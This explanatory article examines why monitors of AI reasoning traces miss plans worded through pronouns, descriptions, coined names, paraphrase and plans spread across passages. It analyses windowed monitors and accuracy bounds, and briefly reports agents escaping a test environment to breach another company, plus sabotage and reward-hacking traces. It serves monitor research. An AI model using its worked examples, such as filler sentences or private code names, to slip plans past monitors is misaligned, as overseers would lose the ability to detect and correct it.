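# Indirect reference in AI reasoning and the text monitors that miss it

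## What text monitors read and what indirect reference is

A text monitor is a classifier or language model that reads text from another AI model and decides whether to flag it. Companies use monitors to catch harmful requests and answers and, increasingly, harmful intentions that appear in what an AI system writes while working on a task. Indirect reference means picking out a person, thing or plan without its usual name, so that the reader needs other text or knowledge to identify it. "Her", "the woman who does the roses" and "our usual arrangement" all refer indirectly. People often write this way without noticing, and language models learned to write from people. A monitor can read every word of a forbidden plan and still fail to flag it, because no single passage names what the plan is about.

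### Why developers read reasoning traces

The most informative text is often the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before answering, and they base the reward on the final answer.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with about forty authors from AI companies, public institutes and universities, makes the case for monitoring these traces. Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones as the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can carry a late result back to the early layers only by writing it down and reading it again. A long enough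 chain of steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, a model could reason internally but often writes out its reasoning anyway, a tendency that Korbak and colleagues consider useful but less dependable.

Because the reward depends on the outcome, the trace can also contain things that training has pushed out of the model's answers. In the cases that Korbak and colleagues cite, misbehaving models wrote lines such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor that reads only a model's actions and final answers misses such lines, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that such monitors did far worse than ones that read the trace. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote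 that the trace monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). This is the company's own estimate of what its monitor would have done, so it is weaker evidence than a test.

Korbak and colleagues recommend investing in trace monitoring "only as an addition to existing safety research directions". A trace can look benign while the incriminating reasoning happens in the model's internal activations, and some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes an approach that fits this advice, with trace monitoring as one layer beside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

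The caveat has since become more important. Researchers now use the term monitorability for how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence it gets. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes from two admittedly imperfect proxies that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on the UK AI Security Institute's testing of frontier models before release. It reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

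Where it holds, the working-memory argument shows that certain information has to pass through the trace, but not that it will appear in one place under its usual name. A model can read its own earlier text each time it adds a token, so a pronoun can work as well as a name. A monitor will find such a reference harder to catch than an explicit statement like "Let's sabotage".

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, leaves the same problem open. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz's version requires a monitor that flags dangerous reasoning whenever the model writes it in unencoded language, but showing that a monitor can do this is outside the paper's scope. That work would have to cover indirect reference, because when a monitor misses a plan due to its wording, the lack of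 a flag looks just like evidence that the model had no such plan.

### The auditor and the gardener

In a small artificial example, an AI assistant does the paperwork for an estate under the rule that totals go only to the auditor and hours only to the gardener. Its reasoning trace contains four sentences: "Dana is the auditor", "Rosa is the gardener", "Send her the totals", "Send her the hours". Each "her" could mean Dana or Rosa, which gives four readings.

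| Who gets the totals | Who gets the hours | The rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Rosa | kept |
| Dana | Dana | broken: the auditor gets the hours |
| Rosa | Rosa | broken: the gardener gets the totals |
| Rosa | Dana | broken on both counts |

When both introductions come before both instructions, the rules of English don't determine which woman each pronoun refers to. Rosa is mentioned last, which suggests that she gets the totals, but the order of the names suggests that Dana gets the totals and Rosa gets the hours. A reader who knows the rule may also resolve the pronouns by assuming that the assistant followed it, which is a bad habit in a monitor, even if it is generous in a colleague.

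Interleaving the sentences removes most of the doubt. The assistant keeps the rule in the trace "Dana is the auditor. Send her the totals. Rosa is the gardener. Send her the hours", but breaks it twice when the same four sentences are reordered as "Rosa is the gardener. Send her the totals. Dana is the auditor. Send her the hours".

### Filters, classifiers and prompted models

A word filter, the simplest text monitor, flags any text that matches a list of words or patterns. A filter that looks for "totals" and "gardener" in the same sentence flags neither interleaved trace. A looser filter that looks for both words anywhere in the trace flags both traces. Its detection rate (the share of harmful cases it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) are then both 100%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases correctly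 passed, is 50%, the same as guessing. Filters are still attractive because they take almost no compute to run and anyone can see why one flagged a text.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of relying on the list. Its builder collects texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and fits a model that scores new texts. It can recognise wordings that nobody listed if they resemble its training examples. Whether it can connect "her" with Rosa depends partly on its training and partly on its window, the stretch of text it processes to produce each score. A monitor of any type that scores short passages separately and then combines the scores is a local monitor. More training cannot remove the limits set by short windows.

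The remaining option is to prompt a general language model. The builder states the rule in plain words, supplies the trace and perhaps a record of the monitored model's actions, and asks for a verdict. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier work had mostly prompted language models less capable than the ones they monitored, without giving them worked examples. Prompting a model has since become routine. Taylor and colleagues say language models commonly review an agent's actions, its trace or both. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, third-party organisations and governments use AI monitors. Of the three monitors, only a prompted model can apply a rule such as the estate's directly to people it has never come across, though it still has to work out who they are.

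### Five forms of indirect reference

Pronouns are the form of indirect reference that linguists have studied most. Linguists call the dependence of one expression on another anaphora, and the earlier expression the antecedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anaphora* gives the example "John left. He said he was ill", in which "he" refers to whatever its antecedent, "John", refers to. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. For a pronoun, this usually requires earlier text, but it sometimes requires later text, as in "If she doesn't show up soon, Jane will be disqualified". A monitor that judges a trace while the model is still writing it may therefore read a pronoun before the model has written the name.

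Indirect reference can involve statements and actions as well as people. "This" can stand for a whole statement, and a sentence can leave out an action that the previous one named, as in the encyclopedia's "Mary Anne took out the garbage. Claudia did too". In the estate case, "Dana gets the totals. Rosa does too" is a breach, though the sentence about Rosa doesn't mention totals.

Some pronouns don't refer to a particular person, so no name can replace "her" in "Every gardener gets her hours on Friday". Discourse representation theory, which Irene Heim and Hans Kamp developed independently in the early 1980s, handles many awkward pronouns with variables. "A man loves Annie. He is rich" becomes man(x), x loves Annie, x is rich, where "a man" introduces x and "he" reuses it. In the same notation, the trace in the running example gives auditor(Dana), gardener(Rosa), gets(x, totals) and gets(y,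 hours), and the assistant has kept the rule only if x is Dana and y is Rosa.

An antecedent may also lie outside the text. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exophoric Pronoun Resolution in Dialogues with Topic Regularization*, studied conversations about pictures in which speakers used "he" or "that" for things they had never named. They sampled 100 of these pronouns and found that 96% could be resolved from the dialogue alone. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from human conversation rather than reasoning traces, and the correct answers were kinds of thing rather than particular ones. A reader can infer from words like "base" and "batting glove" that "he" is a baseball player, but not which one, and the estate's rule depends on which woman gets the totals. For an AI agent, the counterpart of the picture is everything the model has seen outside the trace, including the user's request,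 files and the results of its own searches.

Descriptions identify something by a property. "Send the totals to the woman who prunes the roses" contains no pronoun or name, so a reader needs both world knowledge (gardeners prune roses) and the earlier line about Rosa to identify her. Philosophers disagree about whether descriptions refer in the way names do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) sets out Saul Kripke's influential point that a name keeps referring to the same person or thing when a speaker considers how things might have gone, whereas a description normally picks out whoever fits it in the situation under discussion. Who fits a description can also change over time. The estate's rule uses the descriptions "the auditor" and "the gardener" instead of names. If Dana hands over the audit to a colleague on Tuesday, "Send Dana the totals" follows the rule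 on Monday but breaks it on Wednesday. The monitor therefore has to track who fits each description as well as who has each name.

Euphemisms and private names both depend on a convention. A whole community shares a euphemism, so most adults know what "we had to let him go" means in an office, but a private name may exist only within one conversation or one trace. Suppose the assistant writes "Call the totals the seedlings" and, many lines later, "Rosa gets the seedlings". The causal theory of reference, which the encyclopedia traces to Kripke, Peter Geach and Keith Donnellan, describes how such names work. Someone fixes the reference by a dubbing ("You are to be called N"), and later users borrow it through a chain of communication, without needing to know any description that fits the bearer. A monitor that missed the dubbing has no description from which to work out the referent. The ordinary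 meaning of "seedlings" can also mislead it, because that meaning is very plausible for a gardener. Kripke's account allows for such reuse. Someone who decides to call the hedgehog in the garden "Napoleon" has introduced a new name, or at least a new use of the old one, and only the intention behind the dubbing distinguishes it from the general's name.

A paraphrase restates a whole claim or action in other words. "Let Rosa know what the columns add up to" names the gardener, Rosa, but tells the assistant to send her the totals without using the words "send" or "totals". To understand it, a reader must know what the words mean and infer that letting someone know a figure has the same effect as sending it. Unlike a description, which stands in for one person or thing, a paraphrase can change every word in the sentence, including the verb, and leave a word filter nothing to match.

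A plan spread over several passages may contain no unusual wording. The assistant writes "The totals are in the blue folder", then two pages later "Rosa takes the blue folder home on Fridays", and much later "Leave the blue folder on the bench until Friday". Each sentence uses ordinary names for things and is harmless alone. The last sentence contains the decision but mentions neither Rosa nor the totals. To find the breach, a reader has to remember all three sentences and draw a conclusion the assistant never wrote down.

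Real text mixes these forms freely. "Do the same for her with the seedlings" contains a missing action ("the same"), a pronoun ("her") and a private name ("the seedlings").

### Omission, codes and ordinary brevity

Indirect reference is one of several reasons a monitor can read a trace and miss what matters, and these reasons have different remedies. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three cases: the trace lacks the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, the trace contains it in a form that humans and other models cannot easily understand, or the trace states it clearly but the monitor still gets the answer wrong.

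Omission means the trace leaves information out. If the assistant sends Rosa the totals after a trace that discusses only the weather, no reader could have known from the trace that it would. Ciphers and hidden codes make a trace hard to understand. Schulz describes encoded reasoning, in which the tokens help the model perform but the thoughts in them are not apparent to human readers or other language models. The three kinds Schulz lists are linguistic drift, where the wording moves away from ordinary language; steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text; and "alien" reasoning.

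Of the ways a monitor can miss reasoning, indirect reference is the closest to an error by the monitor itself, because the information is in the trace, in ordinary language, and a careful person with the surrounding text and the usual background knowledge can generally recover it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage, roughly whether the trace contains the reasoning that matters. The interleaved auditor and gardener traces would score well on both, but a filter would still fail on them.

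Whether a case counts as indirect reference, code or omission depends partly on how much text the monitor reads. If the name "the seedlings" was introduced in a conversation the monitor never sees, it is in effect a code word. If the antecedent of "her" is outside the text the monitor reads, the monitor can't identify the person any better than if the assistant had left the name out. Giving the monitor more text fixes both problems, but it doesn't help with a true omission, where the information was never written down. Anyone investigating a missed case should therefore first check whether a person with the complete record could have caught it.

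People also use indirect wording simply to be brief, without hiding anything. Brabant, Rojas-Barahona and Gardent (2022), in *Active Learning and Multi-label Classification for Ellipsis and Coreference Detection*, studied people asking an automated system about subjects such as books, music and television. A typical exchange opens with "Who created The Orville?" and goes on to "What network airs it?" and "How long does an episode run?" The last question has no pronoun, yet it means little to someone who has not read the first. They labelled roughly 900 follow-up questions by hand and found that 78% made no complete sense without the earlier turns. While 54% referred back to something already mentioned, only 31% contained a pronoun, so a search for pronouns alone would have missed many of these references.

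Those questions were trivia typed by people, and reasoning traces may be more or less elliptical, so how plainly models reason has to be measured separately. Still, a monitor that treated indirect wording as suspicious would have had a 78% false-alarm rate on that set, which contained nothing harmful. Flagging indirect wording wouldn't help in the estate example either, because the trace that follows the rule and the trace that breaks it contain the same two pronouns. The monitor has to work out whom they refer to.

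## What a monitor of short passages cannot detect

To work out whom "her" refers to, a monitor has to see the pronoun and the name together, but many monitors in use read text in pieces that can separate the two. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes software that checks a model's answer as the model writes it. By default, the software reads 200 new tokens at a time plus the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, and it cuts the answer off if any chunk fails. A name and a pronoun 250 or more tokens apart therefore never share a chunk, and when a pronoun is the first new token in a chunk, a name only 51 tokens earlier is left out. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a classifier that checks prompts for attacks, reads up to 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Monitors of reasoning traces can work the same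 way. In *OwlSight*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one by cutting long traces into overlapping windows, scoring each window and averaging the two highest scores.

### The same sentences in two orders

The two interleaved estate traces show how a monitor that reads only short windows can miss violations. They contain the same four sentences, but the assistant keeps the rule in one and breaks it twice in the other, where the introductions of Dana and Rosa are swapped.

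Suppose a monitor scores each sentence separately and combines the scores without regard to order, for instance by taking the highest or the average. It gets the same four scores for both traces, so it cannot distinguish them. If it flags each with probability p, its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both p, and its balanced accuracy is (p + 1 − p)/2, or 50%, however good the model that scores the sentences.

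Two-sentence windows solve this case, because "Rosa is the gardener. Send her the totals" occurs only in the trace that breaks the rule. But suppose the assistant writes "Save the file" before each of the four sentences. Every two-sentence window now holds one "Save the file" and one informative sentence, and the two traces contain the same windows, each the same number of times. Windows of w sentences fail in the same way once w − 1 identical filler sentences stand before each of the four. A person would still take "her" to mean the last woman mentioned.

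The filler at the very beginning also matters because, without it, "Save the file. Dana is the auditor" would occur only in the trace that breaks the rule, and a trained monitor could learn to treat that harmless pair of sentences as a sign of a breach.

Identical filler is a strong assumption, and research on DNA sequencing shows how long the repeated stretches must be. Sequencing machines read short fragments, which a program then has to assemble. *Reconstruction of Strings from their Substrings Spectrum* (Marcovich and Yaakobi, 2019) cites a theorem by Ukkonen that if no stretch of L − 1 symbols occurs twice in a text, the collection of all its overlapping windows of L symbols determines the whole text. *Do Read Errors Matter for Genome Assembly?* (Shomorony, Courtade and Tse, 2015) gives the exact threshold for circular sequences. Reconstruction fails when a text has the form A x B y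 A z B and the repeated stretches A and B are each at least L − 1 symbols long, because x and z can then be swapped without changing the collection of windows. In the estate traces, A and B are filler, x and z are the two introductions, and y contains "Send her the totals".

Ordinary prose rarely repeats two long stretches word for word in that alternating pattern, so a program that received all the overlapping windows at once could usually rebuild the trace. Most of the information is lost later, when a local monitor reduces each window to a score.

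### What the scores leave out

A smaller example isolates that damage. A trace begins with "Dana is the auditor" or "Dana is the gardener" and ends with "Send her the totals" or "Send her the hours". All four combinations are equally likely. Under the same rule, totals may go only to the auditor and hours only to the gardener.

| First sentence | Second sentence | The rule | Flagged for "gardener" or "hours"? |
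|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is the auditor | Send her the totals | kept | no |
| Dana is the auditor | Send her the hours | broken | yes |
| Dana is the gardener | Send her the totals | broken | yes |
| Dana is the gardener | Send her the hours | kept | yes |

A monitor that reads only one of the two sentences has a balanced accuracy of 50%, since each possible sentence occurs in one compliant trace and one breach. A monitor that scores both sentences separately and flags the trace if either looks bad can reach 75% at most. The monitor in the last column of the table does this by treating "gardener" and "hours" as bad, which catches both breaches but also flags half the compliant traces. Treating "gardener" and "totals" as bad gives 25%, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that flags a trace only when both sentences look bad can also reach 75%, but it then misses half the breaches.

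Adding a trace's two sentence scores and flagging the trace when the sum exceeds a threshold doesn't help. The two breaches together contain each of the four possible sentences once, as do the two compliant traces, so both pairs have the same total score. To flag both breaches, the monitor would need that total to be more than twice the threshold, but to pass both compliant traces, it would need the same total to be at most twice the threshold. The monitor therefore gets at least one of the four traces wrong, and its accuracy stays at 75% or below.

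With only two windows, the average of the two highest scores is half their sum, so the rule that Yan and colleagues used has the same limit. Their monitor would read a trace this short in one piece, however. It also receives the task description with every window, so a name can be missing from its input only if that name was introduced in the trace.

A monitor that reads the two sentences together can reach 100%. A monitor can also reach 100% by giving "auditor" and "totals" a score of 1, giving "gardener" and "hours" a score of 0, and flagging the trace when the two scores differ. But these scores represent each sentence's content rather than how suspicious it is, so comparing them amounts to reading the two sentences together.

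Flagging a trace whenever any passage looks bad also produces more false alarms as traces get longer. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, independently of one another, will flag 63% of harmless traces that are a hundred passages long. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had language models check step-by-step physics solutions for errors. In one condition, the monitors judged each step as it arrived, and the whole solution was flagged if any step was. The paper reports that condition separately, partly because its false alarms accumulate with length. The monitors could see the earlier steps, so the accumulation comes from letting one step flag the whole solution, not from reading only short passages.

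### A limit for any monitor

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a bound that holds for every monitor, however capable. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of harmless texts and P₁ that of harmful texts. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ give to any one set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both. The bound is:

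balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

To prove the bound, let A be the set of texts that the monitor passes. The monitor passes harmless texts with probability P₀(A) and flags harmful ones with probability 1 − P₁(A). Its balanced accuracy is the average of these, which equals 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2. By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed TV. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is a mixture of monitors that don't, so it can't beat the best of them. A monitor reaches the bound by passing exactly the texts that are more probable under P₀ than under P₁. Xu acknowledges that the inequality is classical and presents its use for measuring monitors as new.

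In practice, a builder chooses among monitors of a certain kind, such as those that read one passage at a time. Let TV_C be the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) that any monitor in such a class can achieve. Xu then splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = (1 − TV)/2 + (TV − TV_C)/2 + (1/2 + TV_C/2 − balanced accuracy)

The first term is the irreducible part, which covers what no reader of the text could know, including errors due to omission. The second covers what this class of monitor can't express. Xu calls it knowledge because the monitors in the paper fall short when they lack information. The third, utilisation, is the accuracy that this particular monitor could have achieved but didn't.

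In the two-sentence example, no compliant trace is identical to a breach, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the irreducible part of the shortfall is zero. The best monitor that flags a trace if either sentence looks bad has a balanced accuracy of 75%, so using this kind of monitor loses at least 25 percentage points. One with a balanced accuracy of 60% loses another 15 points, which better training could recover.

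Xu's split extends to windows with one more step, though Xu does not take it. For monitors whose verdict depends only on the collection of windows in a trace, TV_C is the total variation distance between the window collections of harmless and harmful traces. It can't exceed TV, because every set of window collections corresponds to a set of traces, so the maximum runs over fewer sets. In the four-sentence example with filler, TV is 1 and TV_C is 0, so the ceiling drops from 100% to 50%. The whole loss comes from restricting the monitor to this class. A larger model or more training can reduce only the utilisation part, so recovering those 50 points requires a monitor that processes more text at once or keeps track of order.

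In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of reasoning-trace monitors differently. They treat a monitor as predicting the model's action from the prompt and trace, then judging that action. Poor predictions produce an information gap, and poor judgements produce an elicitation error. The loss of accuracy compared with an ideal monitor is at most the square root of twice the sum of the two, each measured as a divergence between probability distributions.

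A monitor that resolves "her" to the wrong woman predicts the wrong recipient, so it has an information gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current language models because these models have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning, but that reason does not apply to pronouns. They also show that the information gap disappears when a model monitors itself. That result assumes the monitor reads the whole prompt and trace, so it may not hold for a copy of the model that reads one window at a time.

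### How much of the available signal models use

Xu also built a test that fixes the total variation distance (TV) exactly. A customer asks a shared service for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states a value. The monitor has to decide whether that value came from another customer's data. The test covers forty such fields, each with a pool of four interchangeable values. When both customers' values are drawn at random from the same pool, a leak looks exactly like a correct answer and TV is 0. To set TV to a higher value, Xu draws the other customer's value from a different field's pool in that fraction of leaks, which produces answers like "your delivery address is O+".

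At a TV of 0, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a TV of 1, every leak is an obvious mismatch and a 20-line program scores 100%, but the models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. The mean for the seven models tested with and without the instruction rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. At a TV of 0, the same instruction left them at chance (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the theorem implies.

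Most of the original shortfall was therefore in utilisation, because the models had the evidence and could perform the check once told to. A control condition illustrates the knowledge part. Xu marked leaks with one designated value from the correct pool. TV was again 1, but the models scored 49.8% because they could not infer from their knowledge of addresses which one Xu had picked.

The result is only indirect evidence about reasoning traces. The main test used short artificial exchanges about leaked data, although Xu also tried longer transcripts. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind current ones. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the bound, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The remaining 16 points are still unexplained, and since one sentence in the prompt can move the mean by 25 points, other changes to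 the prompt might also affect it.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models and nearly 16,000 reasoning traces. They asked monitors either narrow questions, such as whether a particular email address had leaked, or broad ones, such as whether there was a privacy leak. They scored each monitor by multiplying its detection rate by the share of harmless cases it correctly passed, so a coin toss scores 25 out of 100. The best average for a general-purpose model was 68.25 with narrow questions and 55.09 with broad ones. But on reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task, GPT-5.6-Luna did worse with the narrow question, scoring 11.42 compared with 57.60 for the broad one.

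Neither experiment tested indirect reference. For the estate, the equivalent instruction would be to work out who each "her" refers to before applying the rule. That instruction could reduce the utilisation part of the shortfall, but only if the name is in the passage given to the monitor.

### Windows in formal language theory

Formal language theory gives another way to state the limit. It classifies sets of strings by what it takes to recognise them. *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy* (Rogers and Pullum, 2011) reviews the simplest classes as a guide for experiments on the sound patterns that animals can recognise. The symbols in a string can be sounds, letters or, for the estate, whole sentences.

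A set of strings is strictly local if a scanner can recognise it by sliding a window of fixed length k along each string and rejecting any string that contains a forbidden window. A monitor that flags a trace if any window looks bad works this way. The characteristic property of such sets is that if two strings in the set share a stretch of k − 1 symbols, swapping everything after that stretch produces strings that are also in the set.

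This applies to the two-sentence example when k − 1 copies of "Save the file" separate the two sentences. One compliant trace starts with "Dana is the auditor" and ends with "Send her the totals", and the other starts with "Dana is the gardener" and ends with "Send her the hours". Swapping their endings produces the two breaches. A scanner that raises no false alarms passes both compliant traces, so it must also pass both breaches.

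A monitor for a locally testable set can do more, because its verdict can depend on any logical combination of which windows occur. It can solve the two-sentence example, however far apart the sentences are, by flagging traces that contain both "auditor" and "hours", or both "gardener" and "totals". Rogers and Pullum make the same point about English grammar. In "Which problem did your professor say she thought was unsolvable?", the verb "was" has to agree with "problem" however many times "she thought" comes between them. Two-word windows are enough to check this if the checker records which ones have occurred.

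Even counting the windows doesn't distinguish the reordered four-sentence traces. Rogers and Pullum give an abstract version, in which a string is acceptable only if a B comes before any C. When enough As surround each letter, swapping B and C doesn't change how many times each window occurs. Recognising the pattern requires a relation like "comes before" that works at any distance. In the estate example, the monitor would only need to remember one name, that of the woman introduced most recently before each "her".

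These results concern whether a monitor can classify every string correctly, so one misclassified string counts as a failure even if nobody ever writes it. The total variation bound accounts for how often each text occurs, so it is the better guide to a monitor's error rate.

### Clues in ordinary text

Real traces are less tidy than the estate's, and a breach may be detectable from one short passage. "Send her the totals, but don't tell the auditor" is suspicious whoever "her" is. If 40% of breaches contain a phrase that never occurs in a compliant trace, and the windows are otherwise alike, then TV_C is 0.4 and, by the bound, a monitor of short passages can reach 70% accuracy.

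Clues to what a pronoun refers to can survive even when experts try to remove them. Winograd schemas are sentences written to test whether a machine can resolve a pronoun by common sense, as in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large". Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed a trained language model only the part of each sentence that contained the pronoun and asked it to choose between the two candidates. It was right 64.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On Winogrande, a larger collection that its makers had filtered to remove such clues, it scored 53.1%. With the full sentences, it scored 89.7% and 71.5%. When the model had to get both versions of a sentence right, its partial-sentence scores fell to 33.9% and 22.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

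The objection is therefore partly right, because short passages often contain some information about what lies outside them. But weak clues aren't enough for a good monitor, and the models in Xu's test missed many leaks even when the clue was as plain as a blood group given as an address.

Average results can also make short passages look safer than they are. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of people judge the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. One group also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title, while the other saw only the comment. The groups disagreed on just 13 comments, or 5.2%. However, the group with context judged only 16 comments toxic, and the group without context judged 9 of those not toxic.

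If the verdicts given with context are correct, people without it judged about 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 44% of the toxic ones. Their balanced accuracy was about 71%. The counts are small, and some of the disagreement may not be due to context, because the two groups were different people. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), suggests that context may visibly help only with posts that are sufficiently sensitive to it. A developer who tests a monitor of short passages on ordinary traffic could see high overall accuracy even if the monitor misses most of the harmful cases.

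## Choosing the unit the monitor judges

A builder has to choose the monitor's window, which is how much text it reads before each verdict, and its unit of judgement, which is the piece of text the verdict is about. The unit can be a token, a sentence, a reasoning step or a whole trace, and it can be much smaller than the window. A monitor that reads the entire estate trace but marks only the sentence "Send her the totals" has a one-sentence unit, yet it can still use the rest of the trace to identify "her". A small unit with a large window avoids the main weakness of local monitors, but it makes labelling harder and creates more chances for false alarms.

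### Labelling single sentences

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 reasoning traces by its role in the trace. The traces come from four openly available models that had gone along, wholly or partly, with harmful requests. Of the 16 labels, ten cover harmful roles, such as overriding an impulse to refuse or dividing a harmful task into steps, three cover cautious roles and three cover neutral ones. Eight people in two groups first labelled 691 sentences. Agreement was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set, using some of the human labels as worked examples.

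Claude and the monitors in the experiment both worked one sentence at a time, but Claude saw the request and the whole trace, while the monitors treated each sentence independently. This difference matters because some labels depend on what comes later. "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" counts as real caution if the model goes on to refuse, and as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to comply. In the estate, "The gardener isn't supposed to see the totals" could lead to "so they go to Dana" or to "but send them to her anyway". A monitor that reads only the first sentence can't distinguish these cases.

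On all 16 labels, the best prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro F1 of 0.56, and GPT-4o had 0.41. F1 combines the share of a label's sentences that the monitor finds with the share of sentences it gives that label that actually belong there. Macro F1 averages this over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the dataset scored 0.64 and labelled 77% of sentences correctly. Current models may do better than the prompted ones tested. Because Claude wrote nearly all the labels, part of the gain from fine-tuning may come from learning Claude's labelling habits.

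Finer labels lower the scores considerably. Kakkar and colleagues measured this with probes, which read a model's internal activations instead of its text. The probes scored roughly 0.70 to 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but 0.25 to 0.50 on all 16 labels. Some of the drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right with 16 options than with two. Even so, a good two-label score doesn't show that a monitor can tell whether a model is weighing a rule or dismissing it.

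### Chunks and steps

One thought often takes several sentences. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide reasoning traces into "micro-thought" chunks, each with a single purpose, such as guessing what the user wants, noting that a request may break a rule, or providing harmful content. They used six labels for these purposes and told GPT-4o to merge neighbouring passages that served the same one. On 200 traces that three experts had divided by hand, GPT-4o's boundaries had an F1 of 0.91 and its labels were 89% accurate. Two older methods based on the BERT language model scored below 0.5 on boundaries.

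These figures are good, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) gives two reasons not to let a language model divide the text. The boundaries can change from one run to the next, and the model may alter the text. Most published work instead starts a new step at every blank line. *Reasoning Jury* does so only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence, which works better for code and algebra. A program can also detect blank lines while the monitored model is still writing, whereas Gao and colleagues divide traces that are already complete.

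Smaller units are also harder for people to label consistently. In a pilot for the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raised the second figure to 64%. A test that requires a monitor to name the exact step will therefore penalise it for some disagreements that also occur between human annotators.

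### Judging steps as they arrive

Two designs from 2026 judge every step while the model is still reasoning, but they use the earlier text very differently. *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step three safety scores between 0 and 1. The first comes from a list of sensitive words and patterns, the second from a small model that interprets the step's meaning, and the third from a policy check that uses the wider trace. Their weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, in that order.

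Suppose the assistant has introduced Rosa as the gardener and now writes "Send her the totals". The words are harmless, and so is the sentence on its own, so the first two scores are 1. Even if the policy check detects the breach and gives a 0, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.8. The system doesn't treat the step as plainly unsafe unless the threshold is above 0.8. For borderline steps, it also scores several rewordings and looks for large differences between them, but rewording "Send her the totals" doesn't reveal who "her" refers to.

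The design still helped with the attacks that Pan and colleagues tried. In a sample of 195 prompts, it lowered the share that got an unsafe response from 59% to 12%, while a filter on the final answer lowered it to 45%. The monitored model's accuracy on a standard set of school arithmetic problems also fell, from 90% to 83%. Pan and colleagues suggest that some benchmark prompts contain safety risks, but that seems an unlikely explanation for a drop in arithmetic. False alarms, or rewriting that damages sound reasoning, would explain it better.

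In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a prompted language model the question and all the earlier steps, and ask it to judge only the current step. Their monitor looks for faulty or hijacked reasoning, not harmful content. On 600 flawed traces, it identified the first bad step 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the best existing method. Access to the earlier steps was only part of the reason, because the same model found the first bad step in just 59% of traces when the prompt left out a list of six error types. False alarms, counted per trace, were 2.1% and 5.8% on two sets of correct solutions.

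Comparing these two systems doesn't show how much the earlier text helps, because they also differ in task, model and prompt. Kakkar and colleagues think monitors that can see the trace's history might do substantially better on their labels, but they did not test any.

A monitor told to judge only the current step may miss a breach when references are indirect. Suppose a rule forbids sending Rosa the totals, and the assistant writes "Send her the totals" and, two steps later, "By 'her' I mean Rosa". No reader can tell that the first step breaks the rule when it arrives, and the later step contains no instruction, so the monitor may pass both. At each step, it should judge whether everything written so far, including the new step, breaks the rule.

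### Labelling the point where a text becomes harmful

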